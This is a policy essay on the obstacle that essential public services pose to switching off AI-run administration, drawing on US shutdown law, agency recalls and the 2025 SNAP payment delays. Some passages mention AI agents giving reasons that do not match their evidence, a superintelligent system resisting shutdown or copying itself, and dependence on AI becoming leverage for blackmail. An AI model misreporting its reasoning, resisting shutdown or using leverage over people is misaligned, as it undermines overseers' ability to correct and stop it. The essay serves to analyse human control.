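# Essential public services as an obstacle to switching off AI-run administration

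## What it would mean to switch off an AI-run public administration

Governments have long used software to help work out who gets a benefit, how much tax a household owes, who may open a restaurant and which ambulance goes where. *AI administration* is public administration in which AI systems, rather than officials, do most of the deciding and processing. A *switch-off* ends an AI system's operation and its authority to act in a public service, whatever replaces it. The computers are often easy to stop, but people still need the money, the permit or the ambulance afterwards. A government with no other way to provide these may keep running a system it distrusts.

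### A benefits agency and its AI agents

Suppose a national agency pays unemployment, disability and housing benefits to two million people. AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, using other software) read each application, compare it with tax and employment records, approve or refuse it, and order the payments. Then auditors discover that the agents have been refusing some disabled claimants on grounds that have no basis in law, and that the reasons on file don't match the evidence the agents used. Nobody knows whether the cause is a bad update from the supplier, outside tampering or something in the model itself. The minister wants to switch the system off, but the next payments are due on Monday.

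Switching off the administration could mean three different things. A full stop means the agents cease work and nothing replaces them. This ends the wrongful refusals the same day, even though nobody understands the fault, and no other option acts as fast. But it also ends the rightful payments. Claims keep arriving and form a *backlog*, the cases an agency has received but not yet processed, which whoever takes over will have to clear on top of the normal load.

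The agency could instead replace the agents with another AI system. This makes sense if the problem is limited to one model or supplier, and it preserves the speed claimants are used to. It helps much less if both systems share the fault, for example because their suppliers build on the same underlying model. It doesn't help a government that has concluded that AI should not decide disability claims at all, since the agency would depend on AI as much as before.

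A return to human staff does meet that worry, and it puts a responsible official behind each decision, but the volume of work makes it difficult. The Social Security Administration (2025), which runs the main US pension and disability benefits, reported a daily workload of over 27,000 retirement and survivors' claims and about 122,000 calls to its national telephone number. An agency that had let most of its caseworkers go could not rebuild that capacity over a weekend. Returning staff might also face more applications than before, because claimants can use AI agents too, a problem that *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) examines.

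Whichever of these the minister picks, the past decisions stand. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that once people or other systems have acted on harmful outputs, stopping the source may prevent further damage without undoing earlier damage. The claimants whom the agents wrongly refused in March stay without money until somebody reopens their cases. A real switch-off would probably combine these options, with a full stop first, staff handling the most urgent claims, and perhaps a different system some months later.

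### The continuity barrier

The minister may also do nothing. The *continuity barrier* is the reluctance or inability to switch off an AI system because the service it runs would stop. As an argument it goes like this:

1. Some public services cannot pause.
2. AI systems run those services.
3. No adequate fallback exists.
4. Stopping the AI therefore does immediate and visible harm.
5. Those in charge therefore keep running a system they distrust.

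*Essential services* are those that cannot pause because an interruption would soon endanger life, health, safety or basic subsistence. A service's *tolerable interruption* is the longest time it can stop before the harm becomes unacceptable. This is plausibly minutes for ambulance dispatch and much longer for restaurant licensing. The argument therefore has to be assessed service by service, since it could hold for one office in a ministry but not for another.

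A *fallback* is any arrangement that can keep a service running when its normal system is off, even if it works less well. A *reduced service* is a fallback that delivers a defined minimum, such as paying everyone already registered the same amount as last month. Engineers call this a degraded mode. *Manual operation* is a reduced service that people run with paper, telephones or simple software. *Rollback* means returning to the previous system, which requires that someone has kept it in working order.

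Any of these fallbacks can fail along with the system it is meant to replace. A *shared dependency* is a component, supplier or data source that several services, or a service and its fallback, rely on. Paper forms are of little use to the benefits agency if the only list of claimants is in a database that only the agents can query. Such dependencies can be hard to see from the outside. Goodwin and Salem (2026) point out in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* that Claude, the AI model that the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using, also runs inside Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon products that the US government already relies on.

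The agency could also make a *selective stop*, in which some of a system's functions or payments cease while others continue. For example, it could bar its agents from refusing anyone but let them keep paying claims that they or their predecessors had approved. US law already makes a roughly similar distinction for periods when Congress has not provided funds. Work that the law allows to continue during such a period is called an *excepted function*.

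The last step of the argument assumes that those in charge give more weight to immediate, visible harm than to harm that is slower, more scattered or only probable. Without this assumption, the conclusion doesn't follow, because wrongful refusals are harmful too, and a minister who thought the system dangerous enough might accept a month of disruption to stop it. The assumption seems reasonable for politicians, but it is a guess. The following sections test the premises in turn, mostly against stoppages unrelated to AI, such as government shutdowns, late payments, outages and ransomware attacks.

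### The argument in writing on AI risk

People who write about the dangers of advanced AI have made this argument for some time, usually about whole economies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an "irreversible entanglement" in which separating essential infrastructure and markets from AI would risk collapse, people lose the skills they would need to take back control, and the harm from switching AI off becomes prohibitive. It compares this to the power grid, which no country can shut off without immense harm. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a law article, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) answer the common question of why people couldn't just unplug a dangerous AI. Much of their answer concerns a superintelligent system that resists or copies itself, but they add that shutting down AI built into power grids, communications and finance might disrupt civilization.

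*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a safety engineering method for analysing industrial accidents. One of the ways of losing control that it lists is closer to the minister's position. The people responsible see the need to take a system offline but are unwilling to, because they depend on it operationally, economically or politically. This can happen even if the system is neither hostile nor especially clever.

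*The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, assumes that the most visible harms of restraint grow as dependence spreads, even though the risks of going on would probably outweigh them. Its preferred remedy is a regime that restricts further development but lets existing AI systems keep running. This would spare the benefits agency a disruption if the government were worried about future models, but it wouldn't help if the government distrusted the system already in service.

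These four works reason about what could happen, and none bases its claim on a government that tried to switch off an essential service and could not. They do distinguish between three kinds of ability, which much talk of "kill switches" misses. The minister has *legal authority* if the law lets the government order the stop. The agency has *technical ability* if someone can revoke the agents' access and the agents then actually cease to act. The government has *practical ability* only if it can stop the system and limit the harm because something else can carry the service. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organization that keeps its legal authority and physical access but finds intervention harder and harder because it has no workable alternative. They don't think this is inevitable, since independent fallbacks, retained expertise and tested transition procedures all make interruption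 less disruptive. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure, likewise separate control over a system from the capacity to respond and recover, and an organization can have either without the other.

Legislators have mostly dealt with the technical ability to switch a system off. Druzin and colleagues quote the EU's AI Act, which requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. A factory robot may be safe once it stops moving, but a benefits agency that stops working harms the people who depend on it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, came closer to addressing this problem. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully and to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure.

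Some evidence suggests that dependence is not the usual reason harmful AI keeps running. *The Law of Stop* (2026) covers 632 cases in which a stop was possible but did not happen. In 506 of them (80%), the missing element was a legal authority to carry it out. Where the harm was physical or the system was agentic, the missing element was usually technical. This should lower confidence that the continuity barrier explains most failures to stop AI. The findings are less relevant to the benefits agency, because a government will usually have more authority over its own offices than a regulator has over a private company, and a minister may have both the authority and the technical means to stop the system but lack a fallback.

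Dependence also gives *leverage*, which is power over a decision because harm would follow if one's work stopped. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) warns that an AI system a government depends on could become a tool of blackmail.

### How much administration AI runs in late 2026

Software that decides cases is older than AI agents. In 2013 Michigan introduced a system called MiDAS to automate the review of unemployment claims. According to the Daily Press (2026), more than 40,000 people faced charges of misrepresentation within about two years. The state's Auditor General later reviewed 22,000 of the cases marked as fraud and found that 93% involved no fraud. MiDAS applied fixed rules to records, whereas an AI agent works out its own steps and may handle two similar files differently. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption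 across the federal government* (2026), administrators can trace an odd result from a traditional database query step by step, but the reasons behind an AI system's suggestion to deny someone a benefit may be hard to explain or reproduce. So with older software, a government can often find the bad rule, correct it and run the cases again, provided someone checks the rules. With agents, it may have to choose between trusting the system and removing it.

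By the strict definition, in which AI makes most of the decisions, there is little AI administration on record. The fullest evidence is the US government's inventory of its own AI uses in 2025, published in April 2026. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses, about double the year before. Brookings counts fewer agencies and finds growth of 69%, so the trend is less certain than the total. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that 1,818 of the 3,611 had reached a pilot or deployment. Only 445 of the 3,611 are "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for an outcome. Even that label overstates how much AI decides, since the 215 high-impact uses at the Department of Veterans Affairs include summaries of clinical data and a voice robot for call centres.

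The inventory is also incomplete. Agencies fill it in themselves, intelligence and Pentagon uses are exempt, and Brookings found that over 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency manages the risks. An official could not use the inventory to find out which services could survive a switch-off.

In benefits, the Social Security Administration reported 17 AI uses that support service delivery and claims processing. The agency has used AI for more than 20 years, according to its *Super intelligence at Social Security*. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes the agency's current work to improve a tool that analyses the medical records in disability claims. People still run the decision process that these tools support.

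US states have gone somewhat further. Kansas rebuilt its unemployment system around an AI-enabled platform that decides some claims automatically and leaves staff the cases that need judgment, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026). This is probably the closest American example to the imagined agency, although automatic decisions can be based on fixed rules as easily as on a model. The old system used 1970s technology and was available only 65% of the time, so few people in Kansas will want to return to it. Michigan now has an AI "case reader" for food-benefit applications, built with Google's tools. The state says all applications remain subject to review, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Florida lawmakers have budgeted for an AI check on food-benefit eligibility, Axios' *States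 are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports.

Maryland also has a financial reason to use AI. Its error rate for food-benefit payments was 13.64% in fiscal 2024, which could cost the state up to $240 million a year under new federal rules, and officials hope AI will lower it. The Southern Maryland Chronicle (2026) notes that state policy currently allows no automated decisions without human input.

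The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 126 AI uses in June 2025, up from 10 in 2022. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit for Congress, found that 61% were still in development and that most were for internal efficiency or for compliance and fraud. The only use that the Treasury classes as high-impact is an agentic tool that the IRS has not yet deployed. FedScoop reports that, with this tool, a human remains accountable at every level. There is less evidence on licensing, though PYMNTS lists permits among the work that states have begun to do with AI. Emergency dispatch, where a pause would do harm soonest, falls outside the federal inventory of AI uses because American cities and counties run it, and it is unclear how much their control rooms use AI.

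The United Arab Emirates has announced something much closer to actual AI-run administration. In April 2026 its government set out to move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Ministers' performance reviews will depend partly on how fast they adopt it. The first four agents include one for procurement and one for tax auditing, and the Cabinet has since approved a first list of services for citizens, residents and businesses, along with training for 80,000 federal employees. Much of this is still a plan, and officials are still building the technology and data infrastructure, according to Al Hammadi's *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations*.

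## Deciding which public services cannot stop, and how long the others can

The argument for the continuity barrier assumes that some public services cannot pause. The US government has had to decide which ones unusually often. When Congress fails to pass a spending law in time, the agencies that depend on it must stop part of their work and *furlough* the staff who do it, which means sending them home without pay. Lawyers call this a lapse in appropriations, and most people call it a shutdown. Lapses lasted 35 days in 2018–19, 43 days in 2025 and 76 days in 2026. Funding runs out again on 11 December 2026 (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

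### What US law allows to continue

The Antideficiency Act, which goes back to 1870, forbids federal officials to spend or promise money that Congress hasn't provided. Anyone who knowingly breaks it risks a fine of up to $5,000 and up to two years in prison. Yet according to the Congressional Research Service's *Past Government Shutdowns* (2026), for years many agencies kept working when their funding lapsed and cut back only on less important spending, because they believed that Congress didn't want them to close.

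Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti rejected this view in April 1980. He concluded in a Justice Department opinion that an agency without funds could spend only what it needed to close down in an orderly way, unless another law allowed more. His second opinion, *Authority for the Continuance of Government Functions During a Temporary Lapse* (1981), set out the exceptions that agencies still use. The best known, for emergencies, lets staff keep working if their work has a reasonable connection to the safety of human life or the protection of property, and if delay would be reasonably likely to compromise either "in some degree".

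Congress worried that agencies would read this too broadly, so in 1990 it amended the Act to exclude "ongoing, regular functions of government" from emergencies unless stopping them would imminently threaten life or property. The Justice Department's *Government Operations in the Event of a Lapse in Appropriations* (1995) then changed "in some degree" to "in some significant degree". It gives the example of vehicle maintenance. Neglecting a government car makes it slightly more dangerous, but a brief delay is not an emergency. A former budget official quoted by Federal News Network said, though, that nobody tried to enforce the letter of Civiletti's opinion until the lapses of 1995–96.

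An agency can now work through five questions about each function:

1. Does money other than the lapsed annual funds pay for it? If so, the function is *exempt*, and its staff work and receive their pay as usual.
2. Has Congress expressly allowed the agency to commit money for it in advance? The military, for instance, had an old authority to contract for food, clothing and forage.
3. Does other work that may lawfully continue depend on it?
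4. Does the President need it to carry out constitutional duties?
5. Would stopping it imminently threaten life or property?

A function that meets only one of the last four tests is excepted, and its staff usually work without pay until the lapse ends. If a function meets none of the five tests, it stops.

Social Security pensions continue because of the third question. Congress has permanently funded the pensions through trust funds, but the salaries of the people who send out the payments come from annual funds, which can lapse. Civiletti reasoned that because Congress had ordered the payments by formula and left the money available, it must also have wanted somebody to send them. His reasoning depends on how the budget is structured, not on whether pensioners need the money. Food benefits depend on annual funds, and they lapsed in November 2025 although their recipients are poor.

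The answer to the fifth question depends on what else is running, which matters for any planned switch-off. According to the 1995 opinion, air traffic controllers protect life only while aircraft are flying. If the government grounded the aircraft first, the controllers could go home. Past administrations have assumed that the private economy carries on during a short lapse, so controllers and meat inspectors stay at work. The opinion leaves open whether the same applies to a long lapse, when there might be time to phase in alternatives.

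The White House's Office of Management and Budget makes agencies do this sorting before their funding lapses. Under its *Agency Operations in the Absence of Appropriations* (2025), section 124 of Circular A-11, every agency must publish a shutdown plan and update it at least every two years. The plan must give the number of staff the agency would keep under each legal heading and the legal basis for keeping them. It must cover a lapse of one to five days, any changes if the lapse lasts longer, and how work will resume.

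The Department of Transportation (2026) planned in January 2026 to furlough 10,552 of its 44,625 employees. It would keep 25,666 to protect life and property, 5,168 because other permitted work depended on them, 3,238 because other money paid their salaries, and one because a law expressly authorized that employee's work. A government with AI-run administration could make a similar plan, listing each function of its AI systems instead of each group of employees.

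### How much of the government kept working

The 1995 opinion calls the phrase "shutting down the government" entirely inaccurate, since a real shutdown would close the nation's airports and empty the veterans' hospitals. Staffing during the 2025 lapse, when Congress had passed none of its annual spending laws, supports this. In *Shutdown Reflections*, Kupor (2025), who heads the government's personnel agency, counts about 1.3 million civilian employees as exempt, 400,000 as excepted and 400,000 as furloughed, so about four in five kept working during the longest full shutdown in US history. The Department of Homeland Security kept nearly 95% of its staff at work (Ouellete 2026, *Another Funding Stalemate*).

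These shares are a poor guide to what a country can do without, because they depend heavily on where the money comes from. In 2023 the Treasury expected to furlough over 60% of its workforce if funding lapsed. By 2025 it expected to furlough about 2%, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *How the Federal Workforce is Impacted During a Government Shutdown* (2025). The share fell because the tax agency still had money from a 2022 law.

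The same thing happened in 2026. After a lapse of a few days around the start of February, the Department of Homeland Security went without annual funds from 14 February to 30 April. CBS News' *Trump signs bill funding DHS, ending record-breaking 76-day shutdown* says its immigration enforcement agencies had tens of billions of dollars from an earlier law and carried on mostly as before. Airport screening, the Coast Guard and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) were hit hardest. Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Raids to Continue as Shutdown Threatens Cyber, FEMA* reports that officials told Congress FEMA expected to do only lifesaving work and disaster response, and that airport screeners would keep working but their agency would stop hiring and training.

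A legal right to continue a service doesn't guarantee that staff will come to work. Some air traffic controllers stayed away in 2025, and in 2026 airports had severe shortages of screeners and long queues until back pay began to arrive in March, according to AirlineGeeks' *Trump Signs Bill Funding Most of DHS, Including TSA*. Unpaid suppliers may stop work too. In 2019, contractors who provided meals, security and other services at the federal police training centres stopped after about a month without pay, according to a list of shutdown effects from the Department of Homeland Security (2026).

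### Work that became essential after a few weeks

Agencies also change their minds about what is essential during a funding lapse. On 15 January 2019, the 25th day of that lapse, three agencies announced that they were recalling staff. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) called back inspectors for high-risk foods, six days after halting some inspections, according to Snopes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided it was time to recall inspectors and engineers "after three weeks", Fortune (2019) reported. The IRS recalled staff for the tax season.

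Federal News Network's *Agencies recall employees, shutter more functions as shutdown lingers* reports recalls of 3,600 people at the FAA, 400 at the FDA and 2,500 at the Farm Service Agency, which processes farmers' loans and tax papers. The farm agency opened about 1,000 of its 2,100 offices for at least three days and let farmers postpone loan payments until the shutdown ended, according to TribLive. On day 30 of the shutdown, the FDA was considering recalling more staff, according to Fortune's *FDA May Call Back More Furloughed Staff for Food Safety Checks* (2019).

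These dates show when officials were no longer willing to wait, which could be well before or well after the danger became serious. The gaps of about a week for risky foods and three weeks for aircraft are probably some evidence of how long an interruption is tolerable, since the risk from missed inspections builds up over time. But the tax and farm recalls followed the calendar, because people needed their tax documents in January whether the lapse was ten days old or thirty. Politics mattered too. The Washington Times (2019) noted that bringing workers back would ease the pain the public felt, which an administration in a budget fight has good reason to want.

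### Tax collection

The IRS initially planned to keep 12% of its staff during the 2018–19 funding lapse, to process incoming payments and electronic returns but send no refunds. In January 2019 the White House budget office reversed its earlier position and told the Treasury that refunds could go out. The new plan kept 57.4% of staff. Route Fifty's *Federal Agencies Recall Thousands of Furloughed Workers* (2019) reports that this added more than 36,000 people to the fewer than 10,000 already at work, all unpaid.

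By the end of the five weeks of reduced service, over 5 million pieces of mail were waiting, along with 80,000 replies to audits of tax credits and 87,000 amended returns, according to HuffPost. Most of the staff who help taxpayers in trouble with the IRS had also been at home. GAO, the congressional auditor, found that telephone service fell sharply and paper returns were processed late at the start of the season. The disruption affected most of the tax season, and although the IRS largely recovered over the following months, its performance stayed below the previous year's.

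GAO later ruled in *U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2019) that much of this work had been illegal. The IRS had said that it must process payments, one of the two main activities, to protect government property. GAO agreed that taxpayers' cheques are government property but saw no imminent threat to them, because the IRS could have locked them up unprocessed. It compared the case to that of a Navy aircraft that came down on calm water in 1930 and was in no danger, unlike a fire on government land, which it considered an emergency.

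Refunds were harder to distinguish from Social Security. As with Social Security, Congress has permanently provided the money for refunds, and only the staff who issue them depend on annual funds. GAO still refused to infer that Congress wanted the staff to keep working. It found no sign of that intention in the tax laws, and it accepted the inference for Social Security mainly because the practice was almost 40 years old and reversing it would be "tumultuous". A later GAO letter, *U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2020), records that the Treasury denied any violation and declined to report one.

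GAO seems right about the cheques, and its point is also useful outside the law. Keeping a case safe takes much less work than processing it, and can allow processing to wait for weeks. GAO's distinction on refunds rests more on habit than on principle. A government that wants its switch-off plan to survive a legal challenge would do better to have the legislature name the functions that continue than to leave officials to infer them during a crisis.

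### Licences and approvals

Of all public services, licensing has come closest to stopping completely during funding lapses. Under the Department of Homeland Security's list, dated the day before the 76-day lapse began, the Coast Guard would stop issuing merchant sailors' credentials, normally about 6,000 a month, and commercial vessel documents, normally about 2,000 a month. About 40 bridge permit applications were waiting. If the stop on credentials lasted all 76 days, about 15,000 went unissued.

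At first, such a stop mostly harms people who want to start something new or whose licences are about to expire. In January 2019 American Airlines couldn't put two newly bought aircraft into service, and Southwest had to delay its first flights to Hawaii, because the FAA staff whose approval they needed were at home. Airlines that changed nothing kept flying. A stop of a few weeks is an expensive nuisance, but the harm grows as more licences expire.

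Stopping some approvals also holds up much larger activities, though an official judging by the paperwork alone would probably rank these approvals last. When FEMA loses its authority to sell federal flood insurance, certain federally backed mortgages cannot close, which delays house sales. Vessels may have to wait to enter US waters because nobody is processing the certificates showing that their owners can pay for pollution.

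The imminence test also works poorly for prevention. The federal cybersecurity agency expected to cancel security assessments and exercises for infrastructure operators because it is hard to tie this work to an imminent threat. The department said a long lapse would probably lead to a future weakness. No single cancelled assessment is an emergency, and the law doesn't specify when many of them together become one.

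### Essential for whom, and for how long

US agencies have largely stopped using the word "essential" for work that continues during a shutdown, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Shutdowns and Executive Branch Operations* (2026), partly so that nobody takes it as a judgment of the work's importance or value. Labour law still uses the word. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that oversees labour standards, calls a service essential if its interruption would endanger the life, personal safety or health of all or part of the population, and uses this definition to decide where a government may ban strikes. Hospitals, water supply and air traffic control meet the definition, but the ILO's committee on trade union rights has held that the computer services that collect taxes do not.

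The ILO's test is narrower than the American one because it leaves out property and the President's powers, and it doesn't depend on how a legislature funds the work. Under the ILO's test, a service that isn't essential at first can also become so if a strike lasts long enough. This makes it a better basis for a first list of services that an AI switch-off must not interrupt. Its weakness is that it covers basic subsistence only once people's health is at risk.

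Neither test gives a number, and someone planning a switch-off needs one. Continuity planners, who prepare organizations for fires and computer failures, set a *recovery time objective*, the target time for restoring a function after it stops. It must be shorter than the tolerable interruption, because staff need time to check records and clear the backlog once the system is back. If claimants can manage for five days after a missed payment and the agency needs two days to pay everyone waiting, the objective is three days at most.

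### Ten services in order of urgency

The table applies this approach to ten services that AI systems might one day run. The times are estimates, some informed by past shutdowns and others based only on the harm people would plausibly suffer.

| Service | Tolerable interruption | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency dispatch | Minutes | People can die while they wait, and callers cannot postpone an emergency. |
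| Payments to people already on benefits | A few days after the due date | Many recipients have no savings. A stop between due dates does them no harm. |
| Release of imported cargo | Days | Fresh food spoils, and hospitals and factories hold limited stocks. |
| Inspection of high-risk food | About a week | Risk builds up. The FDA began to resume inspections after six days in 2019. |
| Decisions on new benefit claims | One to two weeks, but days for people with no income | Back pay can make up for a delay, though not for an eviction. |
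| Aircraft inspections and approvals | About three weeks | The FAA recalled its inspectors at this point. |
| Processing of tax payments | Weeks | The agency can lock up cheques, but the government eventually needs the cash. |
| Tax refunds | Weeks | The IRS owes interest on refunds after 45 days, but poorer households may need the money sooner. |
| Credentials for ship crews | One to two months | Sailors with valid papers keep working until the papers expire. |
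| Tax audits | Months | Delay costs revenue and leaves taxpayers waiting, but few people are in danger. |

How long several of these services can stop depends on when the stop happens. The imagined benefits agency discovered its faulty AI agents shortly before payments fell due on Monday. If the auditors had reported just after a monthly payment, the minister would have had nearly four weeks to arrange the next one. A tax agency can stop for far longer in June than in February. Where a government can choose the date of a switch-off, a well-chosen date may help more than an expensive fallback.

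A government can also use a decree to make a longer interruption tolerable. If it extends every licence that is about to expire, much as the farm agency postponed loan payments, the credentials office could probably stay closed for half a year. A decree doesn't help with dispatch or food inspection, because the danger there is physical.

Sorting whole agencies by urgency is too crude, because the same office often does both urgent and less urgent work. During a lapse in federal funding, the research hospital of the National Institutes of Health keeps treating its patients but admits new ones only when medically necessary, according to the Department of Health and Human Services. A benefits agency could similarly separate claimants with no income from those waiting for a small correction.

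### What stays on during a shutdown

During a funding lapse, most computers and all the excepted staff keep working. Gizmodo's *The Shutdown Reveals Just How Automated Our Government Already Is* describes cargo moving smoothly through US ports in January 2019 because software approved correctly filed papers. In the 2013 lapse, before that automation, cargo that needed approval from the environmental agency couldn't move inland, at great cost to importers. Switching off AI administration would take away the automation that kept the ports open in 2019, so the 2013 lapse is probably the better guide to what would happen.

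The IRS could recall 36,000 people because it had already trained them and had sent them home only weeks before. An agency that had handed their work to AI agents years earlier would have no such staff to recall.

Estimates of the harm from funding lapses apply to an AI switch-off better than the evidence about coping does, since a sailor without a credential is in the same position whatever the reason. But they apply only to work that stopped. No lapse shows how long a city could go without dispatch, or a country without pensions, because the US government has never let those services stop for lack of funds.

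One case comes close to a system being off. The Department of Homeland Security listed FEMA's grants software, FEMA GO, as not operational, and billions of dollars for firefighters, police and emergency managers went unpaid. Recipients may have only 45 days to accept a grant, and they could do so only through FEMA GO. FEMA was still looking for another way.

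## Measuring the harm when benefit payments are late

The estimate that people already on benefits can wait only a few days past the due date depends on how little money they have saved. The fullest evidence comes from November 2025, when the US government for the first time failed to fund its main food programme on schedule. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), widely known as food stamps, loads money for groceries onto a payment card once a month. According to Propel's *Millions face crisis if November SNAP benefits are delayed* (2025), some 42 million people were expecting a total of about $8 billion that month, which is roughly $190 each. Most of them are children or elderly.

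### Who received food benefits late

The funding lapse began on 1 October, but that month's benefits arrived as usual. On 26 October the administration confirmed that November's benefits would not arrive as usual. Two federal judges then ordered it to use emergency funds, and it offered partial payments. A further order required full payments, but the Supreme Court put that order on hold. The lapse ended on 12 November.

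Most states spread SNAP payments over much of the month, so a household's wait depended on where it lived and on its usual payment date. *November 2025 SNAP Benefit Disruption* (Gosliner, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of the California recipients who normally get their money early in the month had already missed their date when the state began full payments on 6 November. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the first payments in Texas came more than a week late and that some households received only 65% of the normal amount. About two-thirds of states had paid only part of the benefit or nothing by the time the lapse ended, according to an Associated Press tally in the Tri-State Defender (2025). Partial payments were slow because states had to change how their systems calculated them.

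Some claimants were still waiting for their benefits after the lapse ended. Axios' *When SNAP recipients will receive full November benefits in each state* (2025) lists Georgia, Maryland and Virginia as expecting to finish issuing full November benefits on 18 November, and Illinois on 20 November. A government that switches off an AI system should expect a similar lag between having a working replacement and getting the money to the last claimant.

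### How much hardship the delay caused

Propel, which makes an app that SNAP recipients use to check their balances, surveyed more than 8,900 SNAP households between 31 October and 4 December for *Lasting impact* (2025). As benefits lapsed, 72% of respondents didn't have enough food, benefits or money to meet their basic needs. Once the money had arrived, 49% still didn't. The delay plausibly explains the difference of 23 percentage points. This estimate may be too high, since people who have just received money usually feel better off than people who are waiting for it. It could also be too low, because some of the 49% were still catching up on bills they had postponed.

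Propel's *December 2025 Pulse Survey* (2025) offers a better comparison. It asked 5,785 randomly chosen users in early December when their November money had come. It had come late for 57%, on time for 33% and early for 9%. Those paid late were over twice as likely as the others to have gone without meals, cut down on food, used a food pantry or turned to people they knew for help. Both groups answered in the same three days, so the state of the economy can't explain the gap. Differences between states, or between people with early and late payment dates, might explain some of it. App users may also not be typical of all recipients.

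Balagtas and Bryant (2025), in *Consumer Food Insights*, asked six standard questions about food in the previous 30 days and counted a household as *food insecure* if its answers showed at least two signs of trouble getting enough food. In mid-November, 46% of SNAP households were food insecure, 8.6 percentage points more than in October. The national rate rose from 13% to 16%, the largest monthly rise since the survey began in 2022, then fell to 14% in December (Purdue University, *Consumer Food Insights*, 2026).

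Only 229 SNAP households answered in November, so the margin of error on the 46% is more than six points. The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain. If payments were late for 57% of households, as in Propel's survey, and the whole rise occurred among those households, the delay made about 15 in every 100 of them food insecure.

The US Department of Agriculture cancelled the national food security survey that would normally have gone out in December 2025, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. Official figures will therefore not be enough to determine how much harm late benefit payments cause.

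Smaller studies give a better idea of what households did. Adams, Figueroa and Bean (2026), in *SNAP recipients’ experiences during the 2025 government shutdown*, surveyed 55 women raising young children in South Carolina after SNAP payments were delayed by up to 14 days. Forty-seven said the lapse had affected their benefits. They bought less food or cheaper food, arranged to pay bills later, and paid for groceries in instalments. Twenty-four found new ways to get food, mostly through food banks and similar community sources. A few noticed nothing, because the government reopened before their usual payment date. The women were already in a trial that had recruited people at risk of going hungry, so the shares are a poor guide to recipients in general.

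### Food banks, shops and the days before the missed payment

Some of the harm came before anyone had missed a payment. From January to most of October 2025, the 211 helpline, which refers Americans to local charities and services, received an average of 981 requests a day for help finding food. On 27 October, the day after the administration's announcement, it received 3,324, and two days later 4,214. Schneider (2025), in *Requests for food assistance skyrocket at national helpline*, reports that these volumes matched or exceeded the peaks after recent hurricanes. The data cover all or part of 35 states.

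Spending also fell before the lapse. Numerator's *SNAP Spending in 2026*, which uses household purchase records, puts SNAP households' weekly grocery spending at $233 in early October and $210 by 26 October, a fall of 10%. It recovered in mid-November. Benefits always run low towards the end of a month, but Numerator found no similar fall in 2024, so fear of the lapse probably explains most of the difference. But one of the women in South Carolina spent her October benefits sooner than she wanted because of rumours that the card would stop working.

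If an agency announced a switch-off without saying when it would next pay people, the same rush would probably follow. A sudden switch-off would spare people the weeks of worry but leave them no time to prepare. That might matter less than it seems, because 81% of Propel's respondents in the November surveys said they could not prepare for another week of delay.

Food banks absorbed some of the demand. Gosliner and colleagues sent observers to 12 food distribution sites in California between 8 and 17 November. Eight of the sites served about 5% to 25% more households than usual. At five of them, people began queuing between 3:30 and 6 a.m. Everyone who came received food. The visits took place after California had started paying full benefits, so they missed the worst days. The researchers don't know whether the food would have lasted through a longer delay.

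Food charities probably couldn't make up for late SNAP payments. Adams and colleagues cite an estimate that SNAP provides nine meals for every one from food pantries, so charities would have to grow about tenfold to replace it. A benefits agency therefore can't count on them as its fallback for more than a few days.

Shops also lost money. The NYC Food Policy Center's *Assessing the Impact of the 2025 SNAP Interruption on Food Access* says grocery stores reported sales 20–25% lower, partly because of a wider local slowdown. Nobody repays grocers for sales missed during a delay, although some customers presumably bought more once their benefits arrived.

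### Paying early moved the gap to the following month

A government that expects disruption might pay everyone in advance, as happened during the 2018–19 US government shutdown, when states issued February's food benefits in January. Households lost no money, but they had to wait much longer for their March payment. An estimate in Truthout put about 15 million households at risk of going more than 40 days between payments, and over 4 million at risk of going more than 50.

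SNAP households spent $10 more on groceries in January than a year earlier and $40 (10.5%) less in February, according to Numerator. Most of them evidently didn't, or couldn't, save the early payment. Paying early would help an agency get through a short switch-off, but only if it could make the next payment on time or slightly early.

### Federal workers who missed part of a paycheck

People with more money cope better when a payment is late. When the US government shut down from 1 to 16 October 2013, affected federal workers received a paycheck about 40% smaller than usual, then got the missing pay within two weeks. In *How Individuals Respond to a Liquidity Shock*, Gelman, Kariv and colleagues (2015) used anonymised bank and credit card records from a financial app with more than a million households. They compared the affected workers with other people on the same two-week pay schedule,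 mostly outside the federal government, before, during and after the shutdown.

The median worker had enough in current and savings accounts to cover eight days of average spending, and only five days just before payday. The poorest third had, on average, nothing left the day before they were paid. Affected workers cut their spending by about 58 cents for every dollar of late pay.

Most of the fall in spending reflected delayed payments rather than severe hardship. Workers put off mortgage and credit card payments, usually at little or no cost, and caught up when the money came. They didn't charge more to their credit cards. Some of those with the least money did end up with more card debt because they had skipped repayments, but they cleared it quickly once their back pay arrived. The fall in spending therefore overstates how much less people consumed. The grocery figures for SNAP households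 may also overstate the fall in consumption, but by less, because people eat most groceries soon after buying them.

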